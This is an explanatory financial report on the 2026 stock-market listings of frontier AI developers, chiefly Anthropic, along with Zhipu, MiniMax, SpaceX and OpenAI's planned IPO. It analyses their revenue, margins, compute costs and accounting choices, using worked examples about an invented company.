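# Frontier AI companies on the stock market: can they earn enough, and what do investors require?

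## What does going public involve, and which AI companies have done it?

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build comparable systems, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. During 2026 four companies that develop such models sold shares to the public for the first time, two of them in the largest share sales on record. Investors still disagree about whether the profits will ever justify the money invested.

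AI developers need to raise money because they spend so much before they earn revenue. A developer pays for research and months of computing before it has a model to sell, pays for more computing each time a customer uses that model, and usually starts on the next model while the current one is still finding customers. Google and Meta can cover much of this spending from their older, very profitable advertising businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on.

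Two small Chinese developers have reported losses many times their revenue. Zhipu, based in Beijing, lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing services alone, six times its revenue. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, lost $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

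Private investors can fill such a gap for a long time. OpenAI raised $122 billion from them in March 2026 alone. In an internal letter on December 31, 2025, Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, argued that private markets were still the more efficient source of money for AI startups. By October 2026, private investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion and the company was aiming to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

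### Revenue, margin, profit and cash

In news about these companies, "profit" can mean several different figures, and the same business can look healthy by one and alarming by another. For example, an invented company called Larch sells subscriptions to a small model that translates patents. In one year it supplies $10 million worth of service, which is its revenue. Customer support and inference, the computation that runs the finished model for customers, together cost $4 million. That leaves a gross profit of $6 million, or a gross margin of 60 percent.

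Larch also spent $7 million that year on research and on training, the computation that produces a model, and $2 million on sales staff and offices. These costs left it with an operating loss of $3 million. It paid $0.5 million in interest on a loan and owed no tax, so its net loss was $3.5 million. The gross margin excludes the cost of training, so a company can truthfully report a good margin and a large loss in the same year.

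Larch's bank balance fell by more than $3.5 million. In January it paid $5 million for chips that it expects to last five years, so under accounting rules it counted only a fifth of the price in that year's research costs. A customer also paid $1 million in advance for the next year's service, which is cash but not yet revenue. In total, Larch took in $11 million and paid out $17.5 million. The $6.5 million difference is its cash burn, which determines how soon Larch has to raise more money from investors.

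Many companies also report adjusted operating income, which leaves out items they choose. Suppose Larch had paid $1 million of its salaries in shares instead of cash. Its operating loss would still be $3 million and its cash burn would fall to $5.5 million, but it could report an adjusted operating loss of $2 million by leaving out the share-based pay.

### From confidential draft to open trading

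An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. Anthropic's IPO took a little under six months from the first formal step to the first trade.

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Form S-1 contains the prospectus, which sets out a company's audited accounts and the risks of buying its shares. Confidential submission lets SEC staff question the draft without competitors seeing it. This step commits a company to very little. Anthropic said it gave the company the option to go public, subject to market conditions, and had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

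The public version followed on October 26, and outsiders could then read the accounts. On November 10, Anthropic began its roadshow, the meetings in which a company and its banks present the business to large investors and collect orders. It proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Investors could not buy the shares yet because US law forbids sales until the registration takes effect.

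Orders gathered on the roadshow help determine the price. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) set it at $83, above the range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The sale totaled $81.3 billion, about $17 billion more than the original plan would have raised at the top of its range. Existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of those shares, so just under $2 billion of the total went to them rather than to the company.

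Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong at $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had first expected, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The first trade was at $111.50, 34 percent above the $83 offer price. The difference went to the funds and individuals who had received shares at the offer price and chose to sell, not to Anthropic. The shares closed the next day at $88.30.

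Underwriters, the banks that run the sale, usually also get an option to buy about 15 percent more shares at the offer price within 30 days. It works together with their effort to steady the share price, and a filing by Knowledge Atlas, the name under which Zhipu trades, shows the mechanics clearly:

1. The banks sold 5.6 million more shares than the 37.4 million in the basic offering, so they owed investors shares that they did not have.
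2. On the first day of trading they bought 722,600 shares in the market at or just under the offer price of HK$116.20, which helped to keep the price from falling below it.
3. The price then rose. The banks resold those shares at between HK$190.70 and HK$262, and in February they used the option in full, buying 5.6 million new shares from Zhipu at HK$116.20 to deliver what they owed.

If the price had fallen and stayed down, the underwriters would have bought the missing shares in the market, and Zhipu would have received less money. Anthropic's underwriters also used their option, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The company received about $91.6 billion of that before fees.

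The last and slowest stage is the release of insiders' shares. Employees, founders and early investors normally sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, often about six months. Anthropic staggered the release instead. Staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four more batches, of 303 to 353 million shares each, become available for sale between December 15 and February 2, and about 1.7 billion shares follow shortly after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes these dates from the prospectus. Its author, the fund manager Michael Kramer, expects the extra supply to push down the price, though he grants that many holders may never sell. The releases are large compared with the offering, which sold only 8.4 percent of the company to the public.

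### The listings so far

| Company and exchange | First day of trading | Offer price | Raised at pricing | Raised with extra shares | Valuation at offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, Hong Kong | January 8, 2026 | HK$116.20 | HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) | HK$5.0 billion (about $640 million) | HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion) |
| MiniMax, Hong Kong | January 9, 2026 | HK$165 | HK$4.8 billion ($619 million) | HK$5.5 billion (about $710 million) | About $6.5 billion |
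| SpaceX, Nasdaq | June 12, 2026 | $135 | $75 billion | $85.7 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| Anthropic, Nasdaq | November 19, 2026 | $83 | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion | $1.1 trillion on existing shares; about $1.5 trillion fully diluted |

Headlines have given two valuations for Anthropic because there are two ways to count its shares. About 13.4 billion shares existed after the offering, and at $83 each they were worth $1.1 trillion. A fully diluted valuation also counts shares the company could create from sources such as staff options and convertible notes, which brings the total to roughly $1.5 trillion. Reports of the money raised also vary. The Financial Times put it at more than $100 billion, probably because Anthropic also sold some shares privately at the same time.

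Zhipu first planned to list in Shanghai, but turned to Hong Kong after the Chinese securities regulator did not respond to its plan. The table's dates for Zhipu and MiniMax come from the *Trading Arrangement Notices* that the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) issued for each company. Zhipu's initial sum comes from The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026), and its valuation comes from Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

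Reports differ on how much MiniMax raised in its Hong Kong IPO. SiliconANGLE's *MiniMax raises $619M in Hong Kong IPO* (2026) counted 29.2 million shares, while TechNode's *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong as largest IPO* (2026) gives HK$5.54 billion, which is 15 percent more than those shares would raise. Caixin Global's HK$4.6 billion matches neither figure, possibly because it leaves out fees. The valuation is from Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026).

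SpaceX's $75 billion offering was the largest ever until Anthropic's (Reuters, *Musk's SpaceX Prices Record $75bn IPO at $135 a Share*, 2026). The previous record holder, the oil company Saudi Aramco, raised $25.6 billion in 2019 (Renaissance Capital, *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected*, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI, but its share price is an imperfect measure of what investors think of AI models because it also reflects their views of its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

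Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, called Zhipu the first large-language-model developer on the stock market. Zhipu listed ten months before Anthropic, and MiniMax followed Zhipu a day later. Anthropic is often called the first model maker to go public, but Reuters more accurately called it the first *large* model maker to list. Anthropic's offer price valued it at more than 160 times Zhipu's valuation, and MiniMax had 0.3 percent of the world market for models in 2024. SpaceX was bigger than Anthropic by shares in existence, but models are only one of its businesses. Anthropic's accounts get so much attention because it was the first company near the top of the field to list with models as its main business.

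### OpenAI's moving date

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026, and according to news reports early that month, both it and Anthropic were expected to list in the fall. By the end of the month, OpenAI was considering 2027 instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower valuation because he wanted $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13 percent.

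In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth stayed fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March let the company choose when to list (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the 2027 target at a conference on November 4. By then the company was seeking about $30 billion more from private investors, partly to pay for infrastructure and partly as a cushion in case the listing was delayed again (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

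At the start of December, OpenAI was expected to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) presented this as a delay. The date is later than the fall listing people expected in June, but compared with Friar's statement in August, it only narrows the window. The private round had meanwhile shrunk to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, and investors had committed about $11 billion.

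## What do these companies sell, and how dependable is the revenue?

Frontier AI companies sell access to their models, charging either by usage or a fixed monthly fee. They sell directly to customers and through the large cloud companies, and OpenAI now sells advertising as well. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic received $26.3 billion (79 percent of its revenue) from usage charges and $6.9 billion (21 percent) from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found nearly the same split in the first-half accounts.

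### How customers pay

Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. A programming agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own, might read 500,000 tokens of a company's code and write 50,000, which would cost $3. A programmer who starts 20 such tasks in a day would spend $60, three times the monthly price of Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic subscription.

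Revenue from use can therefore grow quickly without new customers, because the same staff hand over more and longer tasks. It can shrink just as quickly, because customers can cap what their staff use or send easier work to a cheaper model without cancelling anything. Some companies were already objecting to the size of their AI bills by June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

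Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for use up to their plan's limit. Claude Pro is $20 a month, and the Max plans, with higher limits, are $100 or $200. Subscription revenue depends on how many people sign up, which plan they choose and whether they renew. Someone who pays monthly can stop at the end of any month.

Business contracts often combine subscriptions with charges for usage. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges $20 per person per month for at least 20 people, and bills their usage on top at developers' rates. The smallest contract commits the buyer to only $4,800 a year, and the rest of the bill depends on how much its staff use the product. Anthropic has been trying to move enterprise customers to multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, in which they commit to a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens.

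Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already have accounts and purchasing approval there. The same convenience helps Anthropic's rivals, since these platforms also offer other developers' models, and Google offers its own Gemini models alongside Claude.

OpenAI had no advertising business at the start of 2026. It first tested ads on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan, and now sells them. Advertising revenue depends on how many people use the product and what advertisers will pay to reach them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in December that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

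### Run-rate and recognized revenue

AI companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent week's or month's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adds the two, according to its prospectus as described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Recognized revenue counts only sales for a period that has ended.

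When sales are growing, a company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the year. Suppose Larch, the invented patent translator, sold $1 million of service in January and 10 percent more each month after that. Its revenue for the year would be $21.4 million. Its December sales would be $2.85 million, so its run rate at the end of the year would be $34.2 million. That is the revenue Larch would have in the next year if monthly sales stayed at December's level. If sales had been flat all year, the two figures would match.

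Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its recognized revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. The run rate then rose to $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Anthropic recognized $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year, which is close to the May run rate.

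A short window also magnifies unusual events. If the accidental half-billion-dollar bill had fallen within the 28 days, it would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate, about a seventh of the May figure.

In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ads had reached a run rate of $3 billion. OpenAI calculated that from a single day, multiplying the $8.2 million advertisers spent on Cyber Monday, November 30, by 365. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so an ordinary day probably brings in less. Friar said she did not want to "oversell it" and that the business would take time to reach a steady $3 billion. Five days later Brockman put the run rate at $2 billion to $3 billion.

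### Gross and net booking

When a customer buys a dollar's worth of Claude through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps a share. Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI treats a sale through Microsoft's cloud as Microsoft's sale and books only the cut it receives, about 20 cents of each dollar according to Patience. US accounting rules permit both methods, depending on whether the AI company or the cloud company is the main provider of the service.

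The booking method does not change the profit. Suppose a customer pays $1 and the cloud company keeps 30 cents. Under gross booking, the developer reports revenue of $1 and an expense of 30 cents. Under net booking, it reports revenue of 70 cents and no such expense. Either way it has 70 cents left for its other costs, but gross booking makes its sales look 43 percent larger. Anyone who values the company at a multiple of revenue will then pay for the cloud company's share too. Gross booking also raises the reported gross margin, because Anthropic counts the fee as a marketing cost rather than a direct cost of the service.

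Patience considers Anthropic's growth exceptional under either accounting method. The method matters more when investors compare Anthropic with OpenAI, since part of Anthropic's revenue lead comes from counting sales through cloud partners in full. The size of that part depends on how much each company sells through these partners and on the partners' cuts, which vary by agreement.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

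| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

The figures for the two latest quarters come from the amended prospectus of November 2, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Auditors have not yet examined the accounts for the first nine months of 2026. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is Sacra's total for the year minus its total for the first nine months.

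At 47 percent growth a quarter, Anthropic's sales would more than quadruple in a year. That rate is also nearly the same as in late 2025, so the two quarters in between may have been the exception. But the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, and a return to an earlier growth rate does not explain that.

Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent, far below 144 percent.

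Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed Anthropic's slower growth mainly on the models. He wrote that customers disliked several of its Opus releases, that data retention rules put some off its strongest model, Fable, and that OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. These are one commentator's judgments, but by Anthropic's own figures, models it had released in the six months to September 30 brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, so its revenue depends heavily on recent releases.

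Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, took that share as a sign that growth depends mainly on new models. Many of these sales probably came from existing customers who moved to a newer version, so Anthropic does not have to find new buyers twice a year. But those customers compare models whenever a new one appears, and a disappointing release can reduce sales within months.

The run rate suggests that growth over the summer was weaker than the 47 percent implies. Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion in July, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts to about $5.4 billion a month. Recognized revenue from July through September averaged $5.65 billion a month, only about 4 percent more. Most of the quarter's increase had therefore happened by July, during the rise that began in the spring.

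Sacra estimates that the run rate climbed to $80 billion by the end of October, which would mean that growth had resumed. The November 2 amendment still left the company's October figure blank.

Because the record is so short, forecasts differ widely. Cape Fear Advisors calculated eight growth rates from the prospectus, and even the slowest implied revenue of about $193 billion the next year. When it assumed the third quarter's slowdown would continue, it got about $82 billion. Anthropic told investors to expect its growth rate to decline over time.

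### Large customers and repeat spending

Most of the money comes from a small number of businesses. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they accounted for 74 percent of revenue. About 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million. The other 26 percent of revenue came from about 40 million smaller customers, who brought in an average of roughly $230 each.

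Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each, though no customer exceeded 10 percent. The top five's share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter, from an implied 29 percent or so in the first half. Azhar did not consider concentration a major issue, and this decline supports his view. Still, losing an average top-five customer would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 5 percent.

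Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. It will lose some of that revenue if it enforces those rules strictly.

Investors often judge repeat business by net revenue retention, which is what a company's customers from a year ago spend now divided by what they spent then, excluding newer customers. At 100 percent, increases by some customers offset cuts and departures by others. Anthropic reported about 900 percent. In June, before its prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140 percent, with an upper bound of 170.

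A figure of 900 percent means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much in total. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so those customers now account for roughly 70 percent of it. This is strong evidence that businesses that try Claude go on to use it more.

Revenue retention of 900 percent is weaker evidence that customers will stay than that they are spending more. Ten customers who each spent $1 million a year ago would produce that figure if all ten now spent $9 million, or if nine had left and the tenth now spent $90 million. Much of the increase probably came from companies that were only experimenting a year ago, and they can make that jump only once. Retention will almost certainly fall a long way over the next year, even if no customer leaves.

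### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lichtenberg relayed. That was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion. The run rate equals about $12.5 billion a quarter, compared with the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic recognized in its third quarter, though the two companies book cloud sales differently.

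An earlier installment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, based on leaked audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

The Journal attributed the halt in sales growth to a lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI didn't release that model until mid-November. Unless sales rose in October and then fell back, growth had stopped before customers could try it.

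Brockman said in December that ChatGPT subscriptions had picked up in the fourth quarter, and OpenAI built its advertising business from nothing during the year. If both were growing while total revenue was flat, either the gains were small or another line of business was shrinking. That may have been business use, but the reports of total revenue didn't include a breakdown.

A fall in business use would matter because OpenAI has come to depend on business customers. In early November Brockman said that they now provided most of the company's revenue, with its programming tool Codex as a main attraction, according to Kitson. In April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp cited by Axios. In December Brockman said OpenAI was "recommitting to" business sales with a larger team. He also told staff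 that the company's main measure of success would be revenue rather than weekly users.

The change makes OpenAI's revenue more like Anthropic's. A business customer can bring in thousands of times as much as a ChatGPT subscriber, but it can also cut its spending sharply in a single decision.

### Contract, habit and a month's notice

Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion at the end of June. This total, known in accounting as remaining performance obligations, consists of customers' advance payments for future service and amounts they have committed to pay and cannot cancel (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026).

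Anthropic's contracted sum of $13.8 billion equals about 75 days of sales at the third quarter's pace, but only part of it will arrive in the next 75 days because some contracts run for several years. The sum fell from 93 percent of quarterly revenue in June to 81 percent in September, so uncommitted sales were growing faster than committed ones despite the push for minimum spends.

Kahn reported that customers outside these contracts can generally reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice. The prospectus shows that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on customers choosing to stay, although PitchBook had contrasted the company with consumer AI companies, where retention is "behavioral rather than contractual." Businesses keep buying Claude because it is useful, their staff are used to it, and changing models takes some work.

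A company that has built Claude into its own software is probably more likely to keep using it than one whose staff merely prefer it, but it can still leave. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product that competed with Spellbook's, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

Monthly subscribers have the weakest contractual commitment, but as a group they may be steadier than the large accounts. Millions of people deciding separately about $20 a month are unlikely to leave all at once unless a rival product becomes clearly better. However, a few hundred finance departments under the same pressure to cut costs could reduce their AI budgets in the same quarter.

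Advertising is the least certain of these sources. OpenAI has sold ads for less than a year, and even at the Cyber Monday rate, ads would make up only about 6 percent of its revenue.

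## Where does the money go, and do sales cover the cost of serving customers?

Anthropic spent about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and had revenue of $33.2 billion. Compute, the chips and data center capacity for building and running its models, cost $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. The remaining $15.7 billion paid for staff, sales, the cloud companies' share of each sale and everything else.

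### What the money buys

Only part of the compute bill comes from serving paying customers. That part grows with sales, since every token a customer buys takes chip time. Free users take chip time too, but some later subscribe, and OpenAI can now show ads to some of them.

Another part of the compute goes to training the next model, and some goes to experiments that help researchers decide what to train and how. Many of these experiments lead nowhere. The other main costs are staff, who receive part of their pay in shares, and sales, which for Anthropic includes the fees that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep.

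Outsiders know Anthropic's total compute bill but can only estimate what each sale costs to deliver. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes the filing for omitting the number of tokens the models processed and the revenue and cost per token. It notes that US regulators already make oil producers report their average price and cost per barrel, using common definitions.

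### How the placement of costs changes gross margin

Gross margin depends on which costs a company counts as direct. Companies have some freedom in deciding this, and the choice matters a great deal for AI companies.

Larch, the invented patent translator, had revenue of $10 million, a gross margin of 60 percent and an operating loss of $3 million. Suppose that its $4 million of direct costs consisted of $3 million for paying customers' inference and $1 million for customer support. Suppose also that half of its $2 million sales and office budget really paid for the computing behind free trials. Larch could then report any of these margins:

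| Costs that Larch subtracts from revenue | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying customers | $3 million | 70% |
| Inference for paying customers, and support | $4 million | 60% |
| Inference for paying customers and free trials, and support | $5 million | 50% |
| All of the above, and all research and training | $12 million | −20% |

Larch loses $3 million in every row. Its accountants could defend either treatment of the free trials, because the trials work like advertising but use the same computing as a sale.

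People disagree more about how to count the cost of training. A developer can argue that training is an investment, because a finished model can serve any number of customers. Skeptics reply that a developer that stops training loses its customers, so the cost never ends. Who is right depends partly on whether each model earns back its development cost before a better one replaces it.

Published estimates of Anthropic's margin range from 40 to 85 percent, and much of that spread probably comes from different definitions. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of leaked and published figures, gives the lowest estimate, a 40 percent gross margin for 2025, along with $4.1 billion of training costs.

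This evidence is weak, but it fits the prospectus fairly well. A 40 percent margin on revenue of $4.6 billion implies direct costs of about $2.8 billion. Adding training costs brings the total to $6.9 billion, while the prospectus figures imply total compute costs of roughly $7.4 billion for the year.

Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. That now looks too low, because Anthropic had 52 percent of its revenue left that quarter after paying for all its compute, including training and experiments. Its gross margin could be below 52 percent only if support and other direct costs outside compute exceeded its spending on research compute.

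The 85 percent figure comes from the headline of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Compute took 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 58 percent in the third, so an 85 percent margin must leave out most of the compute bill. That margin is probably comparable to the 70 percent in Larch's table, which covers only inference for paying customers.

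So sales very probably do cover the cost of serving customers at Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same of his company in December, describing its business as buying compute and reselling it "at a positive margin." Brockman did not say which costs he was subtracting. A company can earn a positive margin on paying customers and still make very large losses if it spends more than that margin on free users and future models.

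### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic prefers a measure it calls compute efficiency, which avoids the problem of classification by dividing revenue by all compute and infrastructure expense. In the last quarter of 2025, the company brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar of this expense, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Two quarters later it brought in $2.08.

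The revenue-to-compute ratio is useful because the company cannot improve it by moving inference costs into the research budget. But converting it into a gross margin requires knowing how much of the compute was used to serve customers.

If $5 million of Larch's research budget was compute, its total compute bill was $9 million and its ratio of revenue to compute spending was 1.11. A competitor, Alder, could have the same revenue and the same compute bill, but with $8 million of the bill going to serving paying customers and $1 million to training. Alder's ratio would also be 1.11, but its gross margin could be at most 20 percent.

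If both companies doubled their sales without training more, Larch's compute bill would rise to $13 million and Alder's to $17 million. Each would have revenue of $20 million, leaving Larch with $7 million after compute and Alder with $3 million. Investors would want to know which of the two Anthropic resembles, but they cannot tell from the ratio alone.

Anthropic's results for 2026 so far are:

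| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue-to-compute ratio | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion (derived) | 1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion (derived) | 2.08 | +$974 million |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | −$567 million |

The first- and second-quarter compute expenses are calculated from the other figures. Subtracting the third quarter's compute expense from the nine-month total leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. The second quarter's ratio of 2.08 implies an expense of $5.6 billion for that quarter, and the rest belongs to the first quarter.

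The ratio jumped in the spring because sales grew much faster than Anthropic could add computing capacity. The company usually contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in any one quarter are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compared this to an airline that must pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent while its compute costs rose only 64 percent. In the third, revenue rose 47 percent and compute costs rose 77 percent.

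### Why the third quarter ended in a loss

Anthropic's amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, attributed the third-quarter loss "primarily" to two items. One was $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at prices significantly above those in its multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

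Only part of the $5.0 billion was extra cost, because Anthropic would have had to pay for that capacity under any contract. At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion on compute in the third quarter. It actually spent $1.7 billion more, which is a better estimate of the extra cost. Short-term prices about 50 percent above contract prices would explain that whole gap. If short-term prices were closer to contract prices, other causes such as price cuts or more training must have contributed.

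Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. With the charge but at the second quarter's ratio, it would have made about $1.1 billion, so neither the charge nor the change in the ratio would have caused a loss alone.

Anthropic probably began buying short-term compute before the summer. Without short-term purchases, its third-quarter compute bill would have been $4.9 billion, less than its total second-quarter bill. So unless Anthropic cut its long-term capacity while it was short of compute, some of its second-quarter spending was also short-term.

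These purchases will continue as long as demand exceeds Anthropic's contracted capacity. The company says it will replace them with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online, according to Nolan.

### A $104 billion loss and a growing bank balance

Anthropic's accounts for the nine months give very different answers depending on the measure:

| Measure, January–September 2026 | Result | Share of revenue |
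|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$104.0 billion | −313% |
| Operating result | −$1.3 billion | −4% |
| Operating result without the third-quarter donation charge | +$0.7 billion | +2% |
| Adjusted operating income | +$4.1 billion | +12% |
| Cash from operations | +$6.6 billion | +20% |

The net loss is large mainly because Anthropic's value rose. The company had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose Larch borrows $10 million and promises to repay it with a million shares, worth $10 each at the time. If the shares later rise to $50, Larch owes its lenders shares worth $50 million. Accounting rules require it to record the extra $40 million as a loss, although it has paid out no money.

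Convertible notes and similar contracts accounted for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's net loss, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. The operating loss added $1.3 billion. The remaining $8.4 billion or so came from outside its operations, where companies record items such as financing costs and taxes.

Anthropic's filing reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, put the loss at more than $8 billion because he subtracted only the $72 billion note charge from the $80 billion net loss, which left in other non-operating items.

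Mowshowitz dismissed the headline loss because the notes were effectively shares already. He is right that the loss is a poor guide to the business, but each new share issued for the notes still reduces the other shareholders' portion of the company. While any notes remain unconverted, a rise in the share price can also produce another large paper loss, and a fall can produce a paper gain.

Anthropic reported $6.6 billion of cash from operations despite a small operating loss of $1.3 billion, for two main reasons. Its operating costs included about $5.4 billion of items that it removes from its adjusted profit, most of which took no cash, and it earned $2.4 billion of interest on its cash and investments. Adding both amounts to the operating result gives $6.5 billion, close to the reported figure.

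More than a third of the operating cash came from interest on money that investors had supplied. That income will shrink as Anthropic spends the money. Without the interest, the business would still have taken in about $4 billion more than it paid out, compared with a $2 billion outflow in the same months of 2025.

### What the adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating income of $4.1 billion leaves out the cost of share-based pay, share donations and legal settlements, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). It does account for the cost of expensive short-term compute, so the adjusted margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third.

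Pay in shares is clearly a recurring cost. Apart from the third quarter's donation charge, the items Anthropic left out totaled $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion in every quarter of 2026. If it stopped giving staff shares, it would have to pay many of them more cash or lose them to competitors. Investors should therefore treat most of this amount as an ordinary cost, which shareholders bear through dilution.

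The donation charge is harder to judge. It equals about $380,000 for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, which suggests that a few early employees with large holdings gave most of it. Such gifts may have been unusually large before the IPO, but staff can now sell shares and may give more. Settlements are irregular, but Anthropic faces so many legal disputes that it will probably pay more of them.

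Excluding only the third quarter's donation charge, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $0.7 billion over the nine months, so it roughly broke even. That figure is fairer than either the reported loss or the adjusted profit.

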